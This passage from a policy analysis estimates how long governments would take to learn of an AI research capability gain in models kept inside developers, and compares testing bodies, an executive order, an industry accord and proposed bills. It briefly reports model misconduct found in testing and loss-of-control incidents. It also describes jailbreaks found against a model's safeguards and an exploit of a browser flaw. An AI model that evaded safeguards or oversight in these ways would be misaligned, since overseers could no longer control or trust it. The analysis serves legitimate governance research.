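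CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says officials reportedly told CAISI to stop in June. Members of Congress, state regulators and allied governments could have learned from the published reports, so the change may mean that they find out about a capability gain later, but the White House does not.

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and has had early access to models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Such access could reveal a capability gain months before release. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a year later Anthropic declined to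 let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch. Anthropic had let the institute test the previous Mythos model and has not publicly explained the change.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the office can demand information and can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The article adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

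| Body | Power to obtain a model | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None; developers volunteer | Yes, when a developer agrees |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Relies on developers' consent | Yes in the past, but not to Mythos 5.1 before release |
| AI Office (EU) | Can require access for an evaluation | Unclear for models that stay in-house |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | No express power | None under SB 53 |

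California's Office of Emergency Services is the least suited to judging a capability gain. It mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it reports but no access to models. If a quarterly summary contained a surprising result, its staff would probably need help from CAISI, but they might not be able to share the result legally.

### From request to briefing

A government test in the United States starts when a developer offers CAISI a model or asks whether one still in development is capable enough to concern the government. The developer then supplies the model, and government staff give it tasks such as finding flaws in software. They write up the results and discuss them with the company. Someone must then brief an official who can act on the results. Governments rarely publish the dates of these steps.

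The best published testing times come from Anthropic's Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Before its launch in June 2026, the UK institute tested it for jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute found one that worked on single questions, and that it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks after about two days. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, took five days to get a model with an earlier version of the safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

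A US government review of the same model took 18 days, counted from the day the Commerce Department restricted it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials and the company studied a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported, Anthropic trained a new filter to block it, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government then lifted its restrictions.

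| Task | Time | Ordinary progress hidden at a factor of 1.9 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute extends its Fable 5 jailbreak | 2 days | 4 days | 3 weeks |
| UK institute reports Mythos 5's misconduct in a test | 9 days | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| US government and Anthropic review Fable 5 and fix the jailbreak | 18 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Longest testing period under the June executive order | 30 days | 8 weeks | 10 months |

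The 18 days include time spent fixing a problem, so officials needed less time than that to understand it. But these testers were looking for jailbreaks, which can take only hours to demonstrate. Measuring how well a model does AI research could take much longer, because each task may run for days and an expert may have to grade the result.

Models might also have to wait their turn. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in a little under two years, or about two a month. If developers submit a models a month and the office can test c, and a is larger than c, then after t months:

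wait for a newly submitted model = (a − c) × t / c

If developers submitted three models a month and CAISI could still test only two, the wait would reach three months after half a year. If AI progress were 10 times faster than usual, that wait would hide two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. CAISI could test the most important models first if it knew which they were, and even a few of the developers' own test scores would help it choose.

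### The June order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model "under development" qualifies. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

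A developer could use the first of these options for a model it never intends to sell, because the clause doesn't mention release. But the testing period would still never start. The threshold also covers only hacking. A new model that made AI research three times as fast but was no better at hacking than its predecessor could fall below the threshold, even though the government would have good reason to want to know about it.

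Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, so more of the government should hear about a model, but it may be less clear who is responsible for understanding the results.

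During the review, the framework also limits employees' access to the model. If that applies to the developer's own researchers, a company could lose the use of its best research tool for up to 30 days. The more a model speeds up research, the more progress a company would lose, so companies would have a reason to submit their most useful models as late as possible.

The threshold is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says officials will share it only "as appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to cheat on the test, but a company that doesn't know the threshold may not realise it should contact the government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American officials could learn of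 a capability gain sooner and their allies later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the order: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds. The first gap matters most for an internal model, because the criteria and testing period can't help if the company never contacts the government.

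### Auditors who report to the board

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to covering internal models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of the board oversee everything. The monitoring applies during training as well as deployment, so it should begin before a company decides whether to release a model.

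The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to send them to a government. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

| Arrangement | Does it reach models kept in-house? | Who sees the results |
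|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Yes, if the developer offers one | CAISI and specialists from other agencies |
| June order | The developer may ask about one, but the testing period depends on a planned release | Officials from several agencies |
| September accord | Apparently, because monitoring starts during training | The company's board committee |

In December each of the six companies agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed that minimum internal standards would be due by 31 January 2027 and that each company would aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before that meeting, so the first meetings will probably cover plans more than findings.

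*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), describes what a stronger version might involve. Auditors would examine internal deployment and confidential records, including those showing how a company divides its computing power. Full reports would go to boards and executives and, "in some cases", to regulators. It also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. An annual audit alone would therefore be unlikely to detect a sudden capability gain soon after it happened.

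The proposal recommends an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States has for the accountants who audit public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Some findings could still reach a government through state law. California's quarterly summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, arguably including those by outside auditors. But a company could argue that the law covers only its own assessments, and an audit of whether controls work might not count as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

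### Whether intervention makes companies less candid

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

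Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, the UK institute and other testers spent thousands of hours probing these Anthropic models before launch. The US government acted after learning of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic later said that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, officials reacted to the jailbreak within three days but took longer to understand it.

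A developer could easily conclude that early access offers little protection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that the best American companies might become wary of showing their most capable models, for fear of further intervention. Applying Fable 5's later 11.4 percent share of business customers' spending to Anthropic's second-quarter revenue gives an estimated loss of roughly $260 million over 18 days, though the actual loss was probably smaller because customers could switch to an older model. By comparison, California's maximum fine for failing to file a report is $1 million.

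But the government restricted a released model because of what an outside company had found. The episode therefore gives developers a clearer reason to avoid releasing a model than to avoid telling CAISI about it. Avoiding release could still lengthen the awareness delay by postponing the public announcement.

Restrictions on internal use would give companies a stronger reason for secrecy. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees shows that an order can apply inside a developer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, argues that a government willing to block models with dangerous hacking skills could also forbid companies from fully automating AI research. Developers close to full automation would then have the most to lose by reporting their progress, which is the kind of gain governments most need to hear about.

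Companies also have good reasons to cooperate. RUSI's article argues that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out, and that a company already in a dispute with Washington has little power to refuse. Testers' findings have also led Anthropic to improve its defences, and their approval can give a company credibility. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it could tell customers that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

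The public record since June shows more cooperation with the US government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed the executive order (Fortune, 2026), and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also offered staff and computing power for government tests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making this "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

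This evidence is one-sided, because a company that had decided to withhold a model would not announce it. A developer under pressure may also hand over the model it is about to sell, answer every question about it, and never mention the stronger one its researchers are using. Anthropic's promise concerns testing before "broad release", so keeping Model 2 from the government would not obviously have broken that promise.

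### What officials learn informally

Besides using tests and filings, officials meet developers often, and could hear about a new model in conversation long before anyone files a report on it. Anthropic says that in the ten weeks before 30 June it worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the December dates with the six companies.

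The dates for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that this channel is useful but not especially fast. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a critic of the company, said Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The visit came 36 to 65 days after internal use began, and at least six days after Fortune revealed the model. CAISI or an intelligence agency may have known earlier, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

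Senior officials understood the general direction of AI progress by June, when the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of crippling governments was months away. But officials told Axios that China and Japan had caught up faster than those agencies expected. Officials can learn from conversations that a model exists and is alarming more easily than they can learn its test scores or how much of the company's research it does.

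Informal contact and voluntary testing both depend on the company being willing to cooperate, so they can fail at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic need the government's goodwill to sell their models. Safe Superintelligence has nothing on sale, so it has less reason to cooperate.

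## The whole delay, and how much better rules would shorten it

Under the rules in force in December 2026, an American official would probably understand a capability gain in an internal-only model about 68 days after it happened. If the company volunteered nothing and its employees kept quiet, the delay would be about 92 days. Both figures are estimates that combine the lags and channels, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

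### A worked estimate

The estimate concerns a large improvement in a model's ability to do AI research, at a developer resembling OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer files California's quarterly summaries and often talks to officials, but it has no plan to release this model, so government testing before release never begins. All values are in days. The wait for the quarterly summary starts when the company recognises the gain, and the comprehension lag starts when the news arrives. The other inputs start from the gain itself.

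| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | 3 | 14 | 113 | Low and middle are assumptions; high is the time METR took to publish its doubts about Anthropic's July models |
| Wait for the quarterly summary | 15 | 60 | 195 | Assumed drafting time alone; the average wait; the longest wait if the company assesses its models twice a year |
| Company tells officials informally | 36 | 50 | Never | Amodei's visit to Washington, 36 to 65 days after staff began using Mythos Preview |
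| Employee leak that officials believe | 18 | 91 | Never | 1,000 employees know, and officials believe every leak or one in five; a small secret team |
| Outsiders notice | 30 | Never | Never | Fortune's discovery of Mythos Preview; a software gain with no public trace |
| Comprehension lag | 2 | 18 | 90 | The UK institute's work on its Fable 5 jailbreak; the US review of Fable 5; an assumed queue for testing |

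The awareness delay is the time the fastest channel takes, plus the comprehension lag. The legal channel takes the recognition lag plus the wait for the summary, which comes to 18, 74 or 308 days. So:

low = min(18, 36, 18, 30) + 2 = 20 days

middle = min(74, 50, 91) + 18 = 68 days

high = 308 + 90 = 398 days

The low and high totals use the extreme value of every input, so most real delays would fall between them. But a secretive company is likely to search less, tell officials less and let fewer employees know, which makes a delay near the high end more likely than if the inputs were independent.

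The weakest assumption is that the quarterly summary mentions the gain, since a company can honestly report low catastrophic risk from a much stronger model. If each summary has a 50% chance of mentioning the gain, the average delay through the legal channel rises from 92 days to 182, and at 25% it rises to 362. If no summary mentions the gain and nobody reveals it, the delay has no upper limit. The estimate also covers only the time until the first responsible official learns of the gain. That official may work for California, and federal officials could learn much later.

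### Compared with the length of a takeoff

The next table shows how much of a takeoff would be over before an official understood the gain, if the takeoff began on the day of the gain.

| Awareness delay | Three-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days (low) | 2 percent | 5 percent | 22 percent |
| 68 days (middle) | 6 percent | 19 percent | 75 percent |
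| 92 days (middle, but nobody volunteers anything) | 8 percent | 25 percent | All of it |
| 398 days (high) | 36 percent | All of it | All of it |

Officials would have almost two years left in a three-year takeoff even under the high estimate of the delay, but about three weeks left in a three-month takeoff under the middle estimate.

These figures are shares of time, but most of the progress in a takeoff comes late. If the speed-up factor doubled every 60 days throughout a one-year takeoff, the first 68 days would contain only about 2 percent of the progress and the last 68 days about 55 percent. An official who heard about the start 68 days late would have missed little. But if every later report were also 68 days late, the official would learn of more than half the progress only after the takeoff had ended. A single early warning is therefore much less useful than regular, up-to-date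 reports.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their middle values, shows which inputs affect the result most. The calculation assumes that a company cannot tell officials about a gain before recognising it, but that individual employees may notice it immediately.

| Input moved between its low and high values | Delay with every channel open (middle: 68 days) | Delay with only the quarterly summary (middle: 92 days) |
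|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | 68 to 109 days | 81 to 191 days |
| Wait for the quarterly summary | 47 to 68 days | 47 to 227 days |
| Company tells officials informally | 54 to 92 days | Does not apply |
| Employee leak that officials believe | 36 to 68 days | Does not apply |
| Outsiders notice | 48 to 68 days | Does not apply |
| Comprehension lag | 52 to 140 days | 76 to 164 days |

When every channel is open, the comprehension lag matters most. If one channel fails, another can carry the information, but officials still have to understand it. A government dealing with companies that share information readily would therefore gain more from hiring specialists than from shortening a filing deadline.

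When the company and its employees say nothing, the wait for the quarterly summary adds the most to the delay, followed by the recognition lag. A reporting law makes the most difference in this case, so this is the fairest case for comparing proposals.

### What each proposal would change

A legislature could require companies to notify officials whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, such as an agreed score on tests of AI research. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, this rule would cut the delay from 92 days to 35 by shortening the reporting lag. It would not shorten the recognition lag, so if a company took 113 days to decide that its model had crossed the threshold, officials would still be uninformed for 134 days.

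Kwon and Casper warn that companies could game triggers of this kind. To avoid a notice, a developer could test its model with poor tools or put off the test. They also describe a trigger that would require a company to comply once it had used a set total of computing power to run a model. Regulators could check that more easily, but it would follow risk only loosely, because a company could run a weak model for years without danger or get a startling result from a strong one within a day.

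*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that each developer file a confidential federal report every quarter on how far it has automated its AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal follows US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and report major events as they happen. Four business days is at most six calendar days, ignoring holidays, so the delay would fall to 38 days.

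The quarterly reports in ARI's plan could give officials evidence of a gain before the company recognised it, which a threshold notice could not do. Developers would have to report measures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI output that a human has checked. They would have to file these figures even if they had not decided what they meant. If the gain shows up in the figures, a company that needed 113 days to recognise it would still have given officials the evidence after 60 days on average, and the total delay would be 78 days instead of 137. Monthly figures that took three days to compile would cut the total to 36 days. Both totals allow officials 18 days to interpret the figures, but they might need longer if the figures had puzzled the company itself.

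ARI's plan would also cover some companies that current laws miss. It applies to any developer that trains a model above the usual computing threshold and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, regardless of revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing on sale, could qualify.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is more specific about what a report should contain. It lists items on capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. These include scores on public tests of AI research, the share of in-house computing that goes to internally deployed models, and whether those models work unsupervised for seconds, hours or days. A company would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The report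 could be shorter when less had changed.

Standard items would mostly shorten the comprehension lag, because an official could compare each report with the last. Assuming they halved the lag to nine days, the whole delay would be 38 days, or 69 if the company was slow to recognise the gain. The paper also lists four priority items for companies unwilling to disclose everything. Only one of them, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, would directly reveal a gain. A government interested mainly in early warning should instead ask for the test scores first, although according to the paper the most capable models may have close to perfect scores on some of the tests it recommends.

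*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes a more modest federal version. The bill would let the government's evaluators request a developer's own figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of how much work was completed without human review. It would also require federal tests to measure how well a model does AI research by itself, which the June executive order's threshold does not. But the power to request figures would come through the government's testing agreements, which developers sign voluntarily.

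The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and are still seeking comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

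This could shorten all three lags. If the evaluators heard about the gain when the staff did, and took a week to understand it and brief someone senior, the delay would be 21 days. Running their own tests would also make them less dependent on the company noticing the gain. If they tested every 30 days and each test had a 50% chance of catching the gain, they would find it after 45 days on average, and the same week for understanding and briefing would bring the delay to 52 days. The week and the detection rate are assumptions and may be optimistic, since inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw signs of corrosion for years without recognising them.

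The draft has two drawbacks as a source of early warning. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated before then. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would give a company near full automation a strong reason to hide its progress from on-site evaluators.

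Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would therefore learn about a model the company intends to sell before the public did, but the requirement might never apply to a model that stays inside the company, in which case the delay would remain 92 days. A strict release rule could lengthen the average delay across the industry if it led more companies to keep their best models in-house.

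Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive than the SAFE AI Act draft or the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues say it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, private firms the government licenses to assess developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the version introduced in July "a visibility bill at heart".

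The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains several provisions that would help if the revision keeps them:

- Any loss of control over a frontier model, or theft of its weights, would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- The largest developers would have to give verifiers access to unredacted records, including records of internal use.
- Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time.
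- Officials would have to review every report a developer filed under the bill's reporting rules, including the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

The wider definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California's does not. But a harmless capability gain still wouldn't trigger an incident report, so the typical delay would stay at 92 days. Verifiers would help most when the company was slow. A verifier's six-monthly report that took 15 days to draft would arrive 105 days after the gain on average. If it mentioned the gain, it would cut the slow company's delay from 191 days to 123. Employees could have helped sooner, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

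Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | Lag it mainly shortens | Typical delay | Delay if the company takes 113 days to recognise the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarterly summaries | None | 92 days | 191 days |
| Notice within 72 hours of crossing a threshold | Reporting | 35 days | 134 days |
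| ARI's quarterly and material-change filings | Reporting, and recognition through routine figures | 38 days | 78 days |
| The workshop paper's standard items | Reporting and comprehension | 38 days | 69 days |
| SAFE AI Act draft | All three | 21 days | 52 days |
| MONITOR Act | None, if the company never seeks release | 92 days | 191 days |
| FRONTIER Act, on its July terms | Recognition, through outside verifiers | 92 days | 123 days |

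The differences between 35, 38 and 38 days are far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The larger gaps are more reliable. Urgent filings save about eight weeks in the typical case, and rules that produce evidence without waiting for the company's judgement save far more time when the company is slow.

Reforms save less time when companies already talk to governments. With every channel open, ARI's filings would cut the delay from 68 days to 38, a saving of 30 days instead of 54. Such rules are useful partly because a company could stop cooperating.

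### Whether transparency is enough

Advocates of disclosure argue that weeks of warning matter in all but the fastest takeoffs, and the estimate mostly supports this. With ARI's filings, officials would understand the gain 10 percent of the way through a one-year takeoff instead of 25 percent. In a three-month takeoff, they would have 53 days left instead of none. The benefit is smallest in a three-year takeoff, where the typical delay already leaves them most of the time.

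There is also a case for disclosure outside emergencies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Regularly disclosed figures on research automation would help determine whether a feedback loop is speeding up or dying out, and so whether stricter rules are needed.

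Critics reply that the developer still decides what counts as a material change, and the 134-day figure for a threshold notice suggests they are right about rules that depend wholly on that decision. The EU's Code of Practice has the same weakness, because a company updates its model report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds. ARI's routine figures are a better remedy than a stricter definition of "material". Legislators could also require companies to measure each change against the last report they filed, not against last week's model, so that a series of small gains would count as one large gain.

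Measurement is a harder problem. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that an obligation to monitor AI's role in improving AI cannot bind anyone until the field agrees how to measure that role. This is true of a single official score for self-improvement, but less true of the share of computing power that a company gives to autonomous research, which is a crude measure but can be checked by an examiner. Khan also recommends that companies give a regulator the unredacted version of each public report, so that the regulator can tell whether the redactions hide anything important.

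A second worry is that reports will swamp small offices. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the July bill would give one new office, including writing rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing developers' reports, with much of the groundwork due within 180 days. But reading the reports should be manageable. If five developers each filed four quarterly reports and six urgent ones a year, the office would receive about one a week.

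Testing is the more serious constraint. If each of those 30 urgent reports led to a government test, CAISI would need to run 2.5 a month, and it has averaged about two. After a year, the wait for a test would be three months. A wide definition of incidents would add to the load, since California alleges that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 cases of lost control. These figures support the critics on this point, because every channel depends on people who can understand the reports, and warnings could go unread if a reporting law doesn't fund specialists.

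Critics also fear that a central file of companies' secrets would attract spies. Kwon and Casper note that foreign governments may already target internal models, and that competition discourages companies from paying for the security those models need. The models are therefore a more valuable target than the file, and they are on the companies' computers whether or not anyone files a report. Officials can also leave the most sensitive material at the company. The July FRONTIER text would let a developer make its compliance auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with security and access to energy in return for openness about internal systems.

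Some risk would remain even if the file held only test scores and computing figures, because a spy could use them to choose which company to attack. The workshop paper warns that a visible shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to do the same, which is another good reason to keep such figures confidential.

The government might misuse what it learns. Officials who knew about a powerful model before anyone else could demand it for surveillance, favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Keeping the model secret from them would leave the power with the company, and Stix and colleagues warn that a developer could accumulate enough of it, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions. The usual protection is to inform several bodies that can check one another. For example, the July FRONTIER text would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the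 reports, though Congress would get only anonymous annual totals of incidents. But every extra recipient gives spies another target, so legislators cannot fully guard against both misuse and spying, and the estimate of delay does not help them decide which to prioritise.

Disclosure could also make companies less willing to examine themselves, since they cannot report what they haven't found. ARI would protect a developer from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone and for errors it corrects in good faith, but would punish knowingly false statements. This would ease the fear of fines but not remove the fear that an honest report will lead officials to restrict the model, which is likely to worry a developer more.

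The critics' last objection, that no filing rule is quick enough for a takeoff lasting weeks, is plainly right. In a four-week takeoff, officials would understand a report filed under ARI's rules about ten days after the takeoff ended. With evaluators inside the company, they would understand what was happening with a week left, but in a two-week takeoff even the evaluators would typically be too late.

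Supporters can still reply that a takeoff lasting weeks would probably not begin without warning. Before a developer's research ran 50 times as fast as usual, it would probably have run 5 and then 10 times as fast, and the share of work done by AI would have risen too. A government that received monthly figures during that rise could have seen months earlier that a takeoff was becoming possible, though it would not know the day it began. This reply fails if a single discovery causes the whole jump, or if the rule takes effect after the rise has happened.
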